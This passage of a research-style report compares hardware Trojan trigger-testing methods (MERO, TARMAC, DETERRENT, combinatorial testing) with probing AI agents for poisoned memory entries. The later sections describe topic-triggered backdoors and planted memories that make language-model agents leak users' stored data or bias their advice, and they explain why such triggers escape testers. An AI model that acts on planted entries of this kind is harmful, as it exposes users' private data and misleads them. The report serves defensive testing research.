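| s13207 | 865 / 2,504 | 26,926 | 27.8 / 88.9 / 94.4 | 27.8 / 83.3 / 88.9 |
| s15850 | 959 / 3,004 | 32,775 | 3.8 / 48.1 / 79.8 | 2.5 / 38.0 / 68.4 |
| s35932 | 970 / 6,500 | 5,480 | 35.9 / 100 / 100 | 34.0 / 96.8 / 96.8 |
| Average | 724 / 2,857 | 14,534 | 19.7 / 88.7 / 93.5 | 13.4 / 72.3 / 82.8 |

Defect tests activated only about one Trojan in five, but with two-net triggers they activated 74.6%. A set of tests that covers each fault once will often produce two particular rare values together by chance, but seldom four.

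MERO's clearest advantage over random testing is that it uses about 85% fewer test vectors. This matters to a manufacturer, who has to apply the tests to physical chips. But generating the tests and estimating their coverage beforehand took 13.5 hours per circuit on average, and almost 45 hours for c7552, on an ordinary computer of the time.

The advantage in coverage is less consistent. Most of the gap between 93.5% and 88.7% comes from s15850, and without that circuit the averages would be 95.5% and 94.5%. The larger gap in Trojan coverage comes from s15850 and c2670. On c2670, random vectors activated 93% of the Trojans but made only 30% visible, while MERO made 90% visible. One likely reason is that MERO activated the same Trojans more often, which gave their effects more chances to reach an output.

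Random testing did better than MERO on c3540 and c6288 by both measures. On c6288, it activated 99.9% of the Trojans, while MERO activated 92.5%. MERO's set for that circuit had 5,014 vectors, a twentieth as many as the random run. When random vectors can produce most of the coincidences, a much longer random test can do better than a short, carefully chosen one.

Increasing *N* beyond the 1,000 that Chakraborty and colleagues chose would lengthen MERO's test sets but probably wouldn't improve coverage much. When they varied *N* on two circuits, coverage rose until *N* was about 200 and then stayed nearly constant.

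Coverage also increased with θ, levelling off above 0.2. The sampled Trojans are drawn from the nets below θ, so raising it adds easier Trojans to the sample and can raise coverage without improving the test. A coverage figure is therefore meaningful only together with θ and *q*. The 93.5% figure applies to random four-net triggers whose values each occur in up to a fifth of random tests, and an attacker would choose rarer triggers. When Saha and colleagues sampled only triggers with a total probability of about one in a million or less, MERO covered fewer than half of them on c7552.

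Designers can also make a circuit easier to test by leaving fewer rare nets in it. According to *Design for Trust utilizing Rareness Reduction* (2023), this shortens MERO's test generation, because MERO needs up to *N* fewer hits for each rare net removed. The remaining nets are also less rare on average, which improves coverage.

### Triggers that count

In principle, repeated hits work well against sequential Trojans with counters. If two independent nets each have a probability of 0.2 and *N* = 1,000, the formula gives *S* = 1,000 × 0.2 = 200 expected activations, more than enough to run a 32-state counter to its end.

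Chakraborty and colleagues tested counters with up to 32 states and two-net conditions on the three circuits with storage elements. The table shows the average trigger coverage, where zero states means a combinational Trojan.

| States | 100,000 random vectors | MERO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.1% | 98.6% |
| 2 | 97.3% | 98.4% |
| 4 | 95.5% | 97.9% |
| 8 | 92.0% | 97.2% |
| 16 | 86.7% | 95.5% |
| 32 | 82.3% | 92.6% |

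MERO's lead over random testing grows with the number of states in the Trojan. At 32 states, average Trojan coverage was 87.7% for MERO and 78.2% for random vectors. The lead again depends on one circuit, s15850, where coverage at 32 states fell to 79.8% for MERO and 48.6% for random testing. On s35932 both methods activated every Trojan, and on s13207 random testing was slightly ahead at 32 states.

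These counters never return to a lower count, and they keep their count while the condition doesn't hold. Chakraborty and colleagues expect similar results for other Trojans that move through a series of equally rare conditions without returning to an earlier state. They note that coverage may change if the Trojan can return to an earlier state, as when a wrong input makes the trigger start over. Meeting the condition 200 times at scattered moments might then fail to activate the Trojan.

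### Tests for a chip whose design is secret

MERO needs the list of gates and connections, both to find the rare nets and to check each bit flip. Someone who buys a finished processor doesn't have that list. *COVERT* (Hasan, Paria and colleagues, 2026) looks for rare conditions in a different processor whose design is public, then tests the purchased one for the same conditions.

They ran ordinary benchmark programs on a simulation of an open-source processor, the mor1kx Cappuccino, and calculated how rare each signal was. For a single net, they used the smaller of its probabilities of being 0 and 1, as in MERO. Because the inputs were working programs rather than random bits, the results show which signals are rare in normal use. A language model then translated the rare signals into events described in words, such as a program reading from a misaligned memory address. Such events also occur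 in other processors that run the same instructions, even if their circuits differ.

Next, a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote a test program for each event. If the program failed to compile, ran too long or didn't produce the event, the software sent the model the error or some successful examples and had it try again. Hasan and colleagues ran the finished programs on two other processors, the Marocchino and the PicoRV32, treating their designs as unknown. The programs produced 79–100% of the events with a rarity of at most 0.05 on the Marocchino, depending on the part of the processor, and 85% on the PicoRV32.

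These percentages can't be compared with MERO's 93.5%, because here a single rare event counts as a trigger, while MERO's figure is for triggers that need four rare values at once. When Hasan and colleagues combined events into longer triggers on the Marocchino, coverage ranged from about 60% in the part that fetches instructions to nearly 100% in the parts that decode them and do arithmetic.

The fetching part had also been the hardest on the original processor. Many of its rare events occur only after a long and varied program has filled and changed the cache, the processor's fast local memory. The language model tended to write short loops aimed directly at the event, which didn't create those conditions.

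## Why does repeated excitation fail on harder triggers, and what works better?

MERO activates most triggers that combine four moderately rare values. An attacker can add a few gates to build a trigger from more nets and rarer values, and MERO's coverage can then fall almost to zero.

Take a trigger with eight independent nets, each of which has its rare value in one random test out of ten. With *N* = 1,000 and *c* = 1, the formula for the expected number of activations gives

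S = 1,000 × 0.1⁷ = 0.0001

A test set that hits every net 1,000 times would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of setting off this Trojan. For the earlier trigger, with four nets at a probability of 0.2, *S* was 8. To get *S* = 1 for the harder trigger, the tester would need *N* = 10 million and a test set of 100 million vectors.

Chakraborty and colleagues reported that MERO activated 94.4% of four-net triggers on the circuit s13207 at θ = 0.2. In *Scalable Activation of Rare Triggers in Hardware Trojans*, Lyu and Mishra (2021) ran MERO on the same circuit with eight-net triggers at θ = 0.1, and it activated 1.9%. The 94.4% figure is probably based on only 18 triggers, but chance can't explain a drop this large.

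A coverage of 1.9% is far better than one in 10,000. MERO's coverage was higher on some other circuits, at 50.6% on c5315 and 76.6% on c6288. Dependence between nets may explain much of the difference. In s35932, so many rare values occur together that 100,000 random vectors activated every sampled trigger.

### Missed nets and missed combinations

MERO often falls short of *N* hits on the rarest nets, as it did on the encryption module. Lyu and Mishra found the same problem in most of their circuits. A larger pool of random starting vectors helps at first but soon makes little difference. MERO also scales poorly because each bit flip needs its own simulation, and a large design could require billions or trillions of simulations.

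Repeated excitation can also fail when every net reaches the target count, because the rare values that a trigger needs may not occur at the same time. In c5315, MERO brought each rare net to its rare value at least 1,000 times and still missed half of the triggers.

Jayasena and Mishra fixed the first problem with a commercial program that generates tests for manufacturing defects. To detect a net stuck at 0, a test has to set that net to 1, so a tester who wants the rare value 1 can use the program to generate a stuck-at-0 test. The program normally returns one test per fault, so they restricted the inputs differently each time until they had *N* different tests.

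On seven benchmark circuits with triggers of one to six nets, this method detected 94.2% of the Trojans, while MERO detected 29.8%. So repetition can work well on triggers of moderate size if the tests actually reach every net.

### Coverage depends on the assumed triggers

In that comparison, MERO detected only 8.2% of the Trojans in s13207, although θ was again 0.2. Jayasena and Mishra used a different range of trigger sizes. They also tested the circuits without scan chains, so they couldn't set the stored bits directly. MERO has therefore produced detection rates of 94.4%, 8.2% and 1.9% on the same circuit.

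A coverage figure holds only for the population of triggers the tester sampled from and the level of control the tester had over the circuit.

Voyiatzis, Stefanidis and Kitsos point out in *Efficient Triggering of Trojan Hardware Logic* that an attacker can build a rare trigger from conditions that aren't very rare individually. For example, twenty independent nets that each have a 50% chance of being 1 will all be 1 in about one random test out of a million, yet none of them would appear on a list of rare nets. This weakens MERO's assumption that conventional tests will catch triggers made of more common values.

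Jayasena and Mishra discuss a published Trojan of this kind, whose trigger uses a register that produces pseudo-random bits. Their methods can target it only if the tester adds the register's nets to the list by hand and the chip's inputs can influence the register. Otherwise, the methods do no better than random tests.

Even for ordinary rare nets, the choice of the threshold θ is a compromise. Lowering it shortens the list of nets and speeds up test generation, but leaves out more nets that an attacker could use.

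### TARMAC and groups of compatible nets

Lyu and Mishra's TARMAC (Trigger Activation by Repeated Maximal Clique sampling) tries to bring as many rare nets as possible to their rare values with a single input. It uses a solver, a program that finds an input satisfying a list of logical conditions or proves that none exists.

The method treats the rare nets as points in a graph and connects two points if some input gives both nets their rare values. The nets of any trigger that can fire form a clique, which is a group of points that are all connected to each other, because the input that fires the trigger gives all of its nets their rare values at once.

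Three nets can be compatible in pairs but not all at once, so TARMAC needs satisfiable cliques, which are groups of nets that one input can satisfy together. These are exactly the groups that could serve as a trigger that can fire.

Lyu and Mishra illustrate this with a circuit that has five inputs, *x*₁ to *x*₅, and four rare nets.

| Net | Rare value | What the inputs must be |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | x₁ = 0 and x₄ = 0 |
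| B | 1 | x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0 |
| C | 1 | x₃ = 0 and x₄ = 0 |
| D | 0 | x₃ and x₄ differ, and x₅ = 0 |

Of the six pairs, only C and D are incompatible, because C requires *x*₃ and *x*₄ to be equal and D requires them to differ. A, B and D form a clique, but no single input satisfies all three, because A requires *x*₄ = 0 and B requires *x*₃ = 0, which makes the two values equal. The largest groups that one input can satisfy are ABC, AD and BD, and each needs one test.

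| Test (x₁ to x₅) | Nets at their rare values | Triggers of two or more nets that it activates |
|---|---|---|
| 01000 | A, B, C | ABC, AB, AC, BC |
| 01100 | A, D | AD |
| 11010 | B, D | BD |

The first test activates four triggers because an input that satisfies A, B and C also satisfies any smaller selection of them. The tester can therefore ignore the smaller groups and write tests only for maximal ones, to which no other rare net can be added. (The same saving with an agent would require one test conversation to cover several topics.)

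Lyu and Mishra prove that one test for each maximal satisfiable clique gives the shortest test set that activates every valid trigger. The set covers every valid trigger because each one lies inside some maximal satisfiable clique. No shorter set can do so, because one test can't satisfy two different maximal satisfiable cliques. If it did, their nets would together form a larger satisfiable clique, and neither would be maximal.

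The theorem applies only to triggers made from the listed nets. It guarantees one activation of each trigger, which may not be enough for a Trojan with a counter, and it doesn't guarantee a visible effect.

For large circuits, a complete set of tests is out of reach. A graph with *n* points can have as many as 3^(n/3) maximal cliques, which for 100 rare nets is about 8 × 10¹⁵. TARMAC instead builds maximal groups at random:

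1. Start with an empty group and treat all the rare nets as candidates.
2. Pick a candidate at random and ask the solver whether one input can satisfy it together with the nets already in the group.
3. If so, add it and drop all candidates that are known to conflict with it. If not, discard it.
4. When no candidates remain, save the solver's input as a test.

The tester decides how often to repeat this. TARMAC also skips the initial check of all pairs of nets. It assumes they are all compatible and removes the line between two nets only when the solver finds a conflict.

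Sampling gives up the guarantee, but it works well when the maximal groups are much larger than the trigger. An eight-net trigger probably lies inside many groups if a typical group has 200 nets, but inside few if a typical group has only 20. Any group that contains the trigger will activate it. An attacker could exploit this by making a trigger almost as large as the maximal groups. Lyu and Mishra consider that unrealistic, because a bigger trigger takes up more space and power and is easier to notice.

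### TARMAC's results

Lyu and Mishra sampled 1,000 valid eight-net triggers for each of nine circuits and gave TARMAC the same number of tests as MERO. The threshold θ was 0.1 for the first seven circuits and 0.005 for the last two. Random testing used 100,000 vectors for the first seven and a million for the last two.

| Circuit | Rare nets | Tests (MERO and TARMAC) | Random | MERO | TARMAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
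| c2670 | 43 | 6,820 | 0.3% | 38.2% | 100% |
| c5315 | 164 | 9,232 | 1.1% | 50.6% | 98.8% |
| c6288 | 169 | 5,044 | 18.9% | 76.6% | 95.0% |
| c7552 | 278 | 14,914 | 0% | 5.6% | 66.5% |
| s13207 | 604 | 44,534 | 0% | 1.9% | 94.4% |
| s15850 | 649 | 39,101 | 0% | 3.0% | 88.7% |
| s35932 | 1,152 | 4,047 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Memory controller | 1,306 | 28,542 | 0% | 0% | 98.6% |
| MIPS processor | 906 | 25,042 | 0% | 0.2% | 95.6% |
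| Average | 586 | 19,697 | 13.4% | 30.7% | 93.1% |

The s35932 benchmark substantially raises the averages for random testing and MERO. Without it, random testing would average 2.5% and MERO 22.0%, while TARMAC would still average 92.2%.

On c2670, a single TARMAC test activated 51.4% of the triggers, more than all 6,820 MERO tests combined. TARMAC was also faster, averaging under two hours per circuit compared with 14 hours for MERO. The MIPS processor took TARMAC about five and a half hours, or six and a half minutes with 64 parallel threads.

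Lyu and Mishra also tested TARMAC on nine Trojans from TrustHub, a public collection of Trojan benchmarks. TARMAC generated its tests from only the golden (Trojan-free) designs and detected eight of the nine. One of the eight had a trigger with 14 nets, five of which weren't on the list of rare nets. The tests still activated it, since a test that satisfies the nine rare nets has a fair chance of also satisfying the five common ones. When TARMAC could analyse the altered designs, it detected all nine Trojans.

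### DETERRENT

TARMAC's random groups often overlap, so many of its tests cover the same triggers. *DETERRENT* (Gohil, Patnaik and colleagues, 2022) uses reinforcement learning to look for fewer and better groups. A program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring higher rewards.

Each round starts with one random rare net, and at every step the program chooses another net to add. If a single input can satisfy every net in the enlarged group, the reward is the square of the group's new size; otherwise it is zero. Successfully adding a fiftieth net gives a reward of 2,500, which encourages the program to keep extending groups when compatible nets become hard to find. After training, a solver generates one test for each of the largest distinct groups.

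A simple version of the program reached only about 70% coverage on the MIPS processor after 12 hours of training. Much of its effort went into choices that could not succeed, so Gohil and colleagues checked all pairs of nets in advance and blocked every choice that conflicted with a net already in the group. On c2670, the program kept returning to similar groups, so they added a penalty for too little variety.

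The table compares the finished program with TARMAC on 100 four-net Trojans per circuit. Each cell gives the number of tests, followed by the trigger coverage.

| Circuit | TARMAC | DETERRENT |
|---|---|---|
| c2670 | 5,306 / 100% | 8 / 100% |
| c5315 | 8,066 / 61% | 1,585 / 99% |
| c6288 | 3,205 / 100% | 2,096 / 99% |
| c7552 | 9,357 / 73% | 5,910 / 85% |
| s13207 | 9,659 / 80% | 9,600 / 80% |
| s15850 | 9,512 / 79% | 6,197 / 81% |
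| s35932 | 3,083 / 100% | 6 / 100% |
| MIPS processor | 25,000 / 100% | 1,304 / 97% |

Gohil and colleagues report average coverage of 95.75% for DETERRENT and 83.5% for TARMAC, but these averages include only the first four circuits. Over all eight, the averages would be 92.6% and 86.6%, and DETERRENT's whole advantage comes from c5315 and c7552.

DETERRENT's reported 169-fold reduction in tests is the mean of the ratios for the seven circuits other than the MIPS processor, and c2670 and s35932 account for nearly all of it. The median ratio is about 1.6, and the total number of tests for the seven circuits falls by about half.

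TARMAC's 61% on c5315 is surprising, because Lyu and Mishra had measured 98.8% on the same circuit with larger triggers and a similar number of tests. Gohil and colleagues wrote their own version of TARMAC, which may explain part of the difference, but the choice of sampled triggers may explain more. Eight nets that can all take their rare values together probably belong to a large group of compatible nets, which random sampling finds easily, while four nets may belong only to a small group.

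In another experiment, Gohil and colleagues trained the program on nets below a threshold of 0.14 and tested it on triggers from nets below 0.1, where it reached 99% coverage. Tests written for a broad population of triggers can therefore work for a narrower group within it, but the experiment doesn't show that they work outside it.

### Combinatorial testing

Combinatorial testing makes no assumption about rareness. The tester chooses a number *t* and builds a test set in which every combination of values on any *t* inputs appears at least once.

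With three inputs and *t* = 2, the four vectors 000, 011, 101 and 110 are enough, because every pair of positions takes the values 00, 01, 10 and 11 across them. Exhaustive testing would take eight vectors. The saving grows quickly with the number of inputs, because each vector covers one combination for every choice of *t* positions.

Voyiatzis and colleagues applied such sets to a circuit for the encryption standard AES, which has a 128-bit key.

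| t | Combinations of t bits out of 128 | Vectors needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32,512 | 11 |
| 4 | 170,688,000 | 112 |
| 6 | 347,111,116,800 | 720 |
| 8 | 366,003,879,014,400 | 17,544 |

They inserted Trojans triggered by a particular pattern in up to eight bits of the key. A set of vectors with *t* at least as large as the number of trigger bits activated the Trojan every time, as the construction guarantees. Against eight-bit Trojans, the set for *t* = 8 produced between 43 and 272 activations. The 720 vectors for *t* = 6 also activated every eight-bit Trojan tested, though the construction doesn't guarantee this.

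Random sets of the same size produced similar numbers of activations. However, the random set of 11 vectors missed 5% of the two-bit combinations, and the one with 720 vectors missed about 4 million of the 347 billion six-bit combinations. A trigger that used one of the missed combinations would go undetected. Combinatorial testing removes that risk for any trigger that depends on at most *t* inputs.

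The guarantee applies to the chip's inputs, not to the internal nets that MERO and TARMAC target. A trigger with eight internal nets may depend on dozens of inputs, so no vector set for *t* = 8 is certain to activate it. Increasing *t* quickly increases the number of vectors needed, and going from seven to eight alone multiplies it by seven.

### Industrial-scale designs

The circuits in these comparisons are tiny by modern standards. The MIPS processor, for example, has 23,511 gates. Jayasena and Mishra tried the methods on four complete designs with 91,000 to 498,000 signals: one for encryption, one for digital signatures and two processor cores. TARMAC failed on all four because it writes each rare net as a logical expression of the inputs, and these expressions became too large. In separate experiments, MERO failed on designs with more than about 100,000 signals.

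Jayasena and Mishra built their own version of the clique method around the program for defect tests. It holds one rare net at its rare value and checks which other rare nets can take theirs at the same time, so it needs one query per net instead of one per pair. This version finished on all four designs.

| Design | Signals | Coverage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES encryption | 90,956 | 91.2% | 2.9 days |
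| Digital signatures | 107,925 | 82.3% | 3.5 days |
| RISCY processor core | 352,968 | 59.1% | 5.4 days |
| RISCV-UE processor core | 497,843 | 54.8% | 6.3 days |

Even these results cover only the 130 rarest signals in each design. The largest core has 19,481 rare signals at θ = 0.01, so the test left out more than 99% of them.

Random sampling also seems less suited to larger designs. In c2670, each of the 130 rarest nets was compatible with at least about 50 of the others. In the AES design, each was compatible with at most about 20, so the groups of compatible nets are smaller and fewer of them contain any given trigger.

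Testers can divide a design into modules and test each one separately. On seven modules with about 2,000 to 14,000 signals, TARMAC covered 68–90% of the triggers and the newer method covered 75–100%. But a trigger that combines nets from different modules could escape these tests.

Scan chains make rare branches much easier to reach in designs that have them. Jayasena and Mishra tested ten TrustHub versions of AES whose triggers sit in rarely used branches of the design's code. Without scan, their repetition method reached 20–100% of the rare branches in runs of 4 to 17 hours, while with scan it reached all of them within 11 seconds. MERO ran for 15 hours on each version and reached none of the rare branches in eight of the ten.

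Recent work on still larger designs mostly uses detectors that analyze the circuit without running tests. In 2025, Popryho and colleagues created seven benchmark designs with up to 1.78 million nodes and 9.68 million connections. Simulating such designs is slow, so they estimated rareness from how hard each net is to control and observe. For an AND gate, for example, the effort of getting a 1 is one plus the total effort of setting every input to 1, while the effort of getting a 0 is one plus the effort of setting the easiest input to 0. A program can calculate these values for every net in time proportional to the size of the circuit.

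Popryho and colleagues then added Trojan-like circuits and tried three machine-learning detectors trained on TrustHub. One couldn't process the four largest designs. The best was only 49–70% accurate, and it marked parts of the affected regions without finding the exact trigger. The study didn't test MERO, TARMAC or DETERRENT, so their coverage on these designs is unknown.

*ADVERSARIAL*, a 2026 paper by the same group, describes existing detection methods as impractical for modern chips. It presents another learned detector, whose training time grows linearly with the number of connections. The paper reports that this detector clearly separates Trojan nodes from normal ones in large designs.

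The test programs of Hasan and colleagues avoid part of the scale problem because they run on the finished processor and need no calculation over its gates. But the team has so far tried the programs only on small open-source cores, one of which has no cache or memory management. The team expects coverage to fall when the purchased processor has features that the reference design lacks, such as memory protection or error correction.

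## What changes when the trigger is a topic instead of a bit pattern?

Chip testers start from a list of nets, look for inputs that give the rare nets their rare values, and compare the chip's outputs with those of a trusted design. Each step has a rough counterpart in testing an agent with a memory store.

| Chip | Agent | Where the comparison breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Net | A topic, or another feature of a conversation | Nobody can list every topic, and a conversation can touch on one only slightly |
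| Rare value | The user raises the topic | The topic may be rare only in tests |
| Test vector | A probe session | The wording matters, and the same session can turn out differently twice |
| Golden design | A copy of the agent without the suspect entry | Other entries may carry the same payload, and harmless entries also affect behaviour |
| Output | The agent's replies and tool calls | Replies vary between runs even when nothing is wrong |

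This pairing is an inference from how the two kinds of system work. The experiments below measure parts of it, but none applied a chip-testing method to an agent's memory.

### Rare in tests, common in use

In the main comparison by Lyu and Mishra, the triggers for the memory controller and the MIPS processor needed eight rare values at once, each with a probability below 0.005. If the nets are independent, the probability of the trigger is below

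0.005⁸ ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹⁹

A computer trying a billion random inputs per second would need about 80 years, on average, to hit such a trigger once. An attacker who can supply the right input themselves can accept these odds.

In Piet and colleagues' experiments, the attacker can't supply the trigger and gets nothing unless the user raises the topic. This suggests a limit on how rare a topic trigger can be and still be useful.

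Suppose someone has 1,000 sessions a year with an assistant and asks about tax in five of them. The topic's probability is 0.005 per session, the same as the threshold for Lyu and Mishra's rarest nets, but it could trigger the payload five times a year. A tester who replayed 1,000 sessions like this user's would have a 99% chance of including at least one about tax.

A developer's test suite may never mention annual income, even though it is an ordinary topic for the user. Developers usually write tests for functions, such as searching the inbox or booking a meeting, and have no particular reason to bring up income.

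This undermines the first step of MERO, which estimates how rare each value is from random simulation. The best equivalent for an agent would be a sample of the user's conversations. Those are private, and they are a poor guide to what the user will discuss next. A person who has just received a diagnosis may start asking about health for the first time, which is also when their health information becomes worth stealing.

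An attacker who reaches many people can use a rarer trigger. If 100,000 users have the same planted entry and one in a thousand meets its trigger within a year, the entry activates for about 100 of them, even though it stays dormant in almost every store.

An agent tester can reach a known topic, such as tax, by typing a question about it, while a chip tester may need a solver to find an input for a known trigger. The hard part of testing the agent is choosing which topics to try and which further conditions to add.

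### No complete list of topics

Lyu and Mishra's test circuits had between 43 and 1,306 rare nets each. Their proof that TARMAC's full method covers every valid trigger depends on having a list of these nets. The proof also assumes a solver that can decide whether a single input can satisfy a given group of nets, and a trigger that is either met or not met.

Unlike bit patterns in a circuit, topics don't form a fixed list. The trigger could be health, medication in general, or one drug taken by one relative. Topics also overlap, people discuss them in many languages, and new ones keep appearing. A tester could write down a thousand topics and try them all, but couldn't prove that the list was complete.

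A chip tester's list can also miss nets that an attacker uses, but the tester can extend it to every net in the circuit. The benchmark c2670 has 1,010 nets with two values each, so its longest possible list has 2,020 items. Topics have no comparable limit. A coverage figure for an agent would therefore apply only to the topics on the tester's list, just as MERO's 93.5% applies only to the triggers that Chakraborty and colleagues sampled.

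Knowing the attacker's aim can shorten the list of topics to test. If the aim is to steal data, a tester can start with topics that might lead a user to reveal it, like the five in Piet and colleagues' experiments. This works less well for payloads that bias advice or sabotage a task. A false preference for one brand of drink, an example in *Hidden in Memory*, becomes relevant when the user goes shopping, and few testers would list shopping as a sensitive subject.

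### How narrow a trigger can be

Most published measurements of narrow language triggers come from backdoors in model weights. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes syntactic triggers, which depend on particular words or other tokens, from semantic triggers, which depend on the text's meaning. A probe with the right meaning but different words can miss a syntactic trigger.

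They trained Llama 2 models to give biased answers about abortion, Joe Biden and OpenAI. A second model scored the answers for negativity, from 0 to 1. The original 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.13. Averaged over the three subjects, the backdoors that used the subject itself as the trigger raised this to 0.21–0.48, and those that needed special words raised it to 0.17–0.22. A subject alone can therefore trigger a backdoor, although the strongest results came from an attack that used training examples from GPT-4, a more capable model. One of the special-word attacks spreads several trigger words over different parts of the prompt and should act only when all are present.

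In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) measured how well topic words work as triggers for data theft. They trained backdoors into three open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. Each trigger was one to five ordinary words from a single field: live streaming, Alzheimer's care, or machine-learning coursework. The words could appear anywhere in the user's question.

When all the trigger words were present, the models looked up the user's stored details and sent them out in 94–99% of cases. Longer triggers worked slightly more reliably than single words. On 5,000 general questions, the share that set off the backdoor by mistake fell from about 1% with a one-word trigger to 0.1% with four or five words.

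A probe on the right subject should fail if it lacks one of the five words, so a tester who runs only one session per subject could easily miss the trigger. The general questions don't measure such near misses, because few of them would concern the same field. But 0.1% of 5,000 questions is still about five activations, so a trained trigger, unlike a logic gate, sometimes fires when its condition is clearly not met.

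It is unclear how far this carries over to memory, where the model determines whether a condition written in words applies. The closest figure comes from *Hidden in Memory*, where 1–2% of unrelated requests set off a harmful action. A carefully worded condition might reduce these accidental activations.

If a payload needs two topics in the same conversation, a tester who tries each topic separately should see nothing. A list of 100 topics has 4,950 pairs to test, and 161,700 groups of three.

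### Retrieval and compliance

Even when the user raises the right topic, a planted entry takes effect only if the software retrieves it and the model then complies with it. Either step can succeed on some attempts and fail on others.

In *Hidden in Memory*, both gates depended on the topic for conversational goals, as they did for harmful actions. The model that selected relevant entries retrieved the false memory for 90–95% of related requests and 3–8% of unrelated ones. Once in the context, it affected 42–85% of related conversations and 0–6% of unrelated ones. Conversations on neighbouring subjects would probably fall somewhere in between, which would make the boundary of a topic trigger gradual.

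*MemoryDojo* measured the two gates in five memory systems. Each agent worked through a sequence of tasks in one of four settings: office work, travel, banking or Slack. The attacker's text appeared once, in the result of a tool call during the first task. For every later task, the researchers checked whether the memory system retrieved any of that text and whether the agent did what the attacker wanted. They used simple payloads first, then payloads that an automated search had refined for each memory system.

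| Memory system | Simple: retrieved | Simple: acted on, if retrieved | Refined: retrieved | Refined: acted on, if retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 90% | 23% | 93% | 47% |
| Graphiti | 33% | 23% | 31% | 30% |
| Letta | 65% | 24% | 72% | 64% |
| Mem0 | 57% | 14% | 72% | 29% |
| Memora | 86% | 24% | 93% | 32% |

With simple payloads, about three-quarters or more of retrievals had no harmful effect. Refining the payload doubled compliance in A-MEM but hardly changed retrieval, so the two can change independently. Mem0's retrieval figures are low partly because it stored the simple payload in only 61% of runs. The later tasks were ordinary ones in the same setting, so these figures don't measure how often a payload fires on sensitive topics. When the agent switched to tasks from another setting, retrieval and compliance both fell, and compliance fell more.

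Retrieval also depends on more than how similar the request is to the planted entry. In one banking run, Graphiti stored the attacker's text in full but returned only related facts that left it out. Memora, by contrast, may find a harmless fact and follow a link from it to the original session, which also retrieves the attacker's text. A probe can therefore miss an entry on its own topic or indirectly reach one on another topic.

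The order of the other entries in the store also affects whether the attack succeeds. Piet and colleagues put the 100 harmless sessions in 20 random orders and repeated the attack with each. With full conversation history, the attack succeeded in every test case for 14 of the orders and far less often for the other six. The standard deviation of the success rate across orders was 33 percentage points with full history and 43 with searchable chunks. A tester who copies the entries but changes their order may therefore get a different result than the user would have.

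A chip tester has to produce a combinational trigger only once to make the Trojan act, but an agent tester needs repeated trials even after finding the right topic.

### One message for every topic

A single TARMAC test can activate many triggers at once. A tester might hope to do the same with one message that mentions every sensitive topic.

Topics suit this idea better than nets in one respect, because they rarely exclude each other. Lyu and Mishra's four-net example needed three tests because some of the nets could not take their rare values together. Someone going through a divorce could ask about tax, health insurance, a court date, a mortgage and a passport in one message.

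Five topics can form 31 combinations of one or more. If a payload only requires certain topics to be present, one message that mentions all five meets the condition for all 31, while five sessions on one topic each would cover only the five single-topic triggers. The logic is sound, but it fails for agents in at least three ways. The evidence for each comes from studies of other questions, so applying it to probe sessions is an inference.

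A payload may activate only when something is absent. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) describes a backdoor for robot-control models that needs a particular starting position, image and marker in the instruction. If the position and image match but the marker is different, the robot is trained to behave normally. A memory entry could likewise contain a condition that keeps its payload inactive in certain conversations.

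If a trigger can require, exclude or ignore each of five topics, there are 3⁵ − 1 = 242 possible conditions. A message that mentions all five topics meets only 31 of these conditions. Chip testers have always faced this problem, because a net's rare value can be 0 as well as 1. Voyiatzis and colleagues used combinatorial test sets that cover both values, and their set of 11 vectors covers every combination of values for any two of 128 inputs. With topics in place of inputs, 11 messages could cover every combination of presence and absence for any two of 128 topics, but each message would have to mention roughly 64 of them.

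Software that searches by embedding similarity usually turns the user's whole message into one vector, or list of numbers. *MULTI3IR* (2026) explains that a single vector can't be close to all the relevant documents if they are scattered. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) describes the same problem in training search models, where a single query vector ends up near the centre of relevant documents that are far apart.

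A simplified calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose *m* topics have vectors of equal length at right angles to each other, and the mixed message has their average as its vector. Its cosine similarity, a common measure of closeness with a maximum of 1, is then the same for each topic:

similarity = 1 / √m

A message about tax alone would have a similarity of 1 to a tax entry. If the message covered five topics, the similarity would drop to 0.45, and with 20 topics to 0.22. Real topics share vocabulary, so the drop would be smaller. But a few general entries about household paperwork could be closer to the message than the planted tax entry and take up all eight or ten places.

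How much this objection matters depends on the memory design. It doesn't apply to an explicit list, and it may matter little in stores as small as those in *Hidden in Memory*, where embedding search returned the false memory for almost any request. It should matter more as the store grows. In *MemoryDojo*, adding a history of about 50 harmless conversations cut the share of later tasks in which Letta retrieved the attacker's text from 56% to 8%. The share also fell in the other four systems.

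A message that lists 20 sensitive subjects may not trigger a planted entry whose trigger is tax, even when the entry is in the model's context. The model has to judge that the conversation is about tax, but the message isn't clearly about any of the subjects and gives the agent no ordinary task. According to *Hidden in Memory*, false memories are most effective when they look like useful background for what the user wants, such as a preference or a workflow requirement. The model might also respond to such an odd message by asking what the user means, and the session would end without testing anything.

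A mixed message may still be worth adding to a set of tests, especially for an agent with an explicit list. It could reveal a payload, for example by making the agent send data to an unknown address, but if it doesn't, the tester still has to try the topics separately. The tester could also try some combinations without the strange wording by using small groups of topics that occur together in ordinary life, such as divorce and property.

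### Where the agent is easier to test

A chip's list of gates includes the trigger but doesn't label it. A memory entry usually has to describe its trigger in words, because the model must recognise when to act. In the tax example, the stored instruction names tax. A tester with access to the store can therefore take topics from the entries, which partly makes up for not having a complete list of possible topics. This doesn't help much with false facts, which contain no condition and take effect whenever they seem relevant.

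The tester can also remove an entry and run the same session again. A chip buyer often has no golden design (a trusted reference) to compare against, and can't cut out a few suspicious gates without damaging the circuit. If an agent stores its memories as separate entries, anyone who can copy the store can make a second copy without the suspect entry and compare how the agent behaves with each.

The benchmark *MemPoison* uses such removals to find out which entry caused a response. It defines the influence of entry *i* as the difference between the response with all the retrieved entries, *r*, and the response without that entry, *r*₋ᵢ:

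Δᵢ = d(r, r₋ᵢ)

Here *d* measures how far apart two responses are. For a dormant payload, the researchers calculate this once in the trigger context and once in a normal one:

activation shift = Δᵢ(trigger) − Δᵢ(normal)

A large positive shift means the entry matters only when the trigger is present. The tester can calculate the shift only after finding the trigger, so it can confirm a suspicion but can't replace the search for topics.

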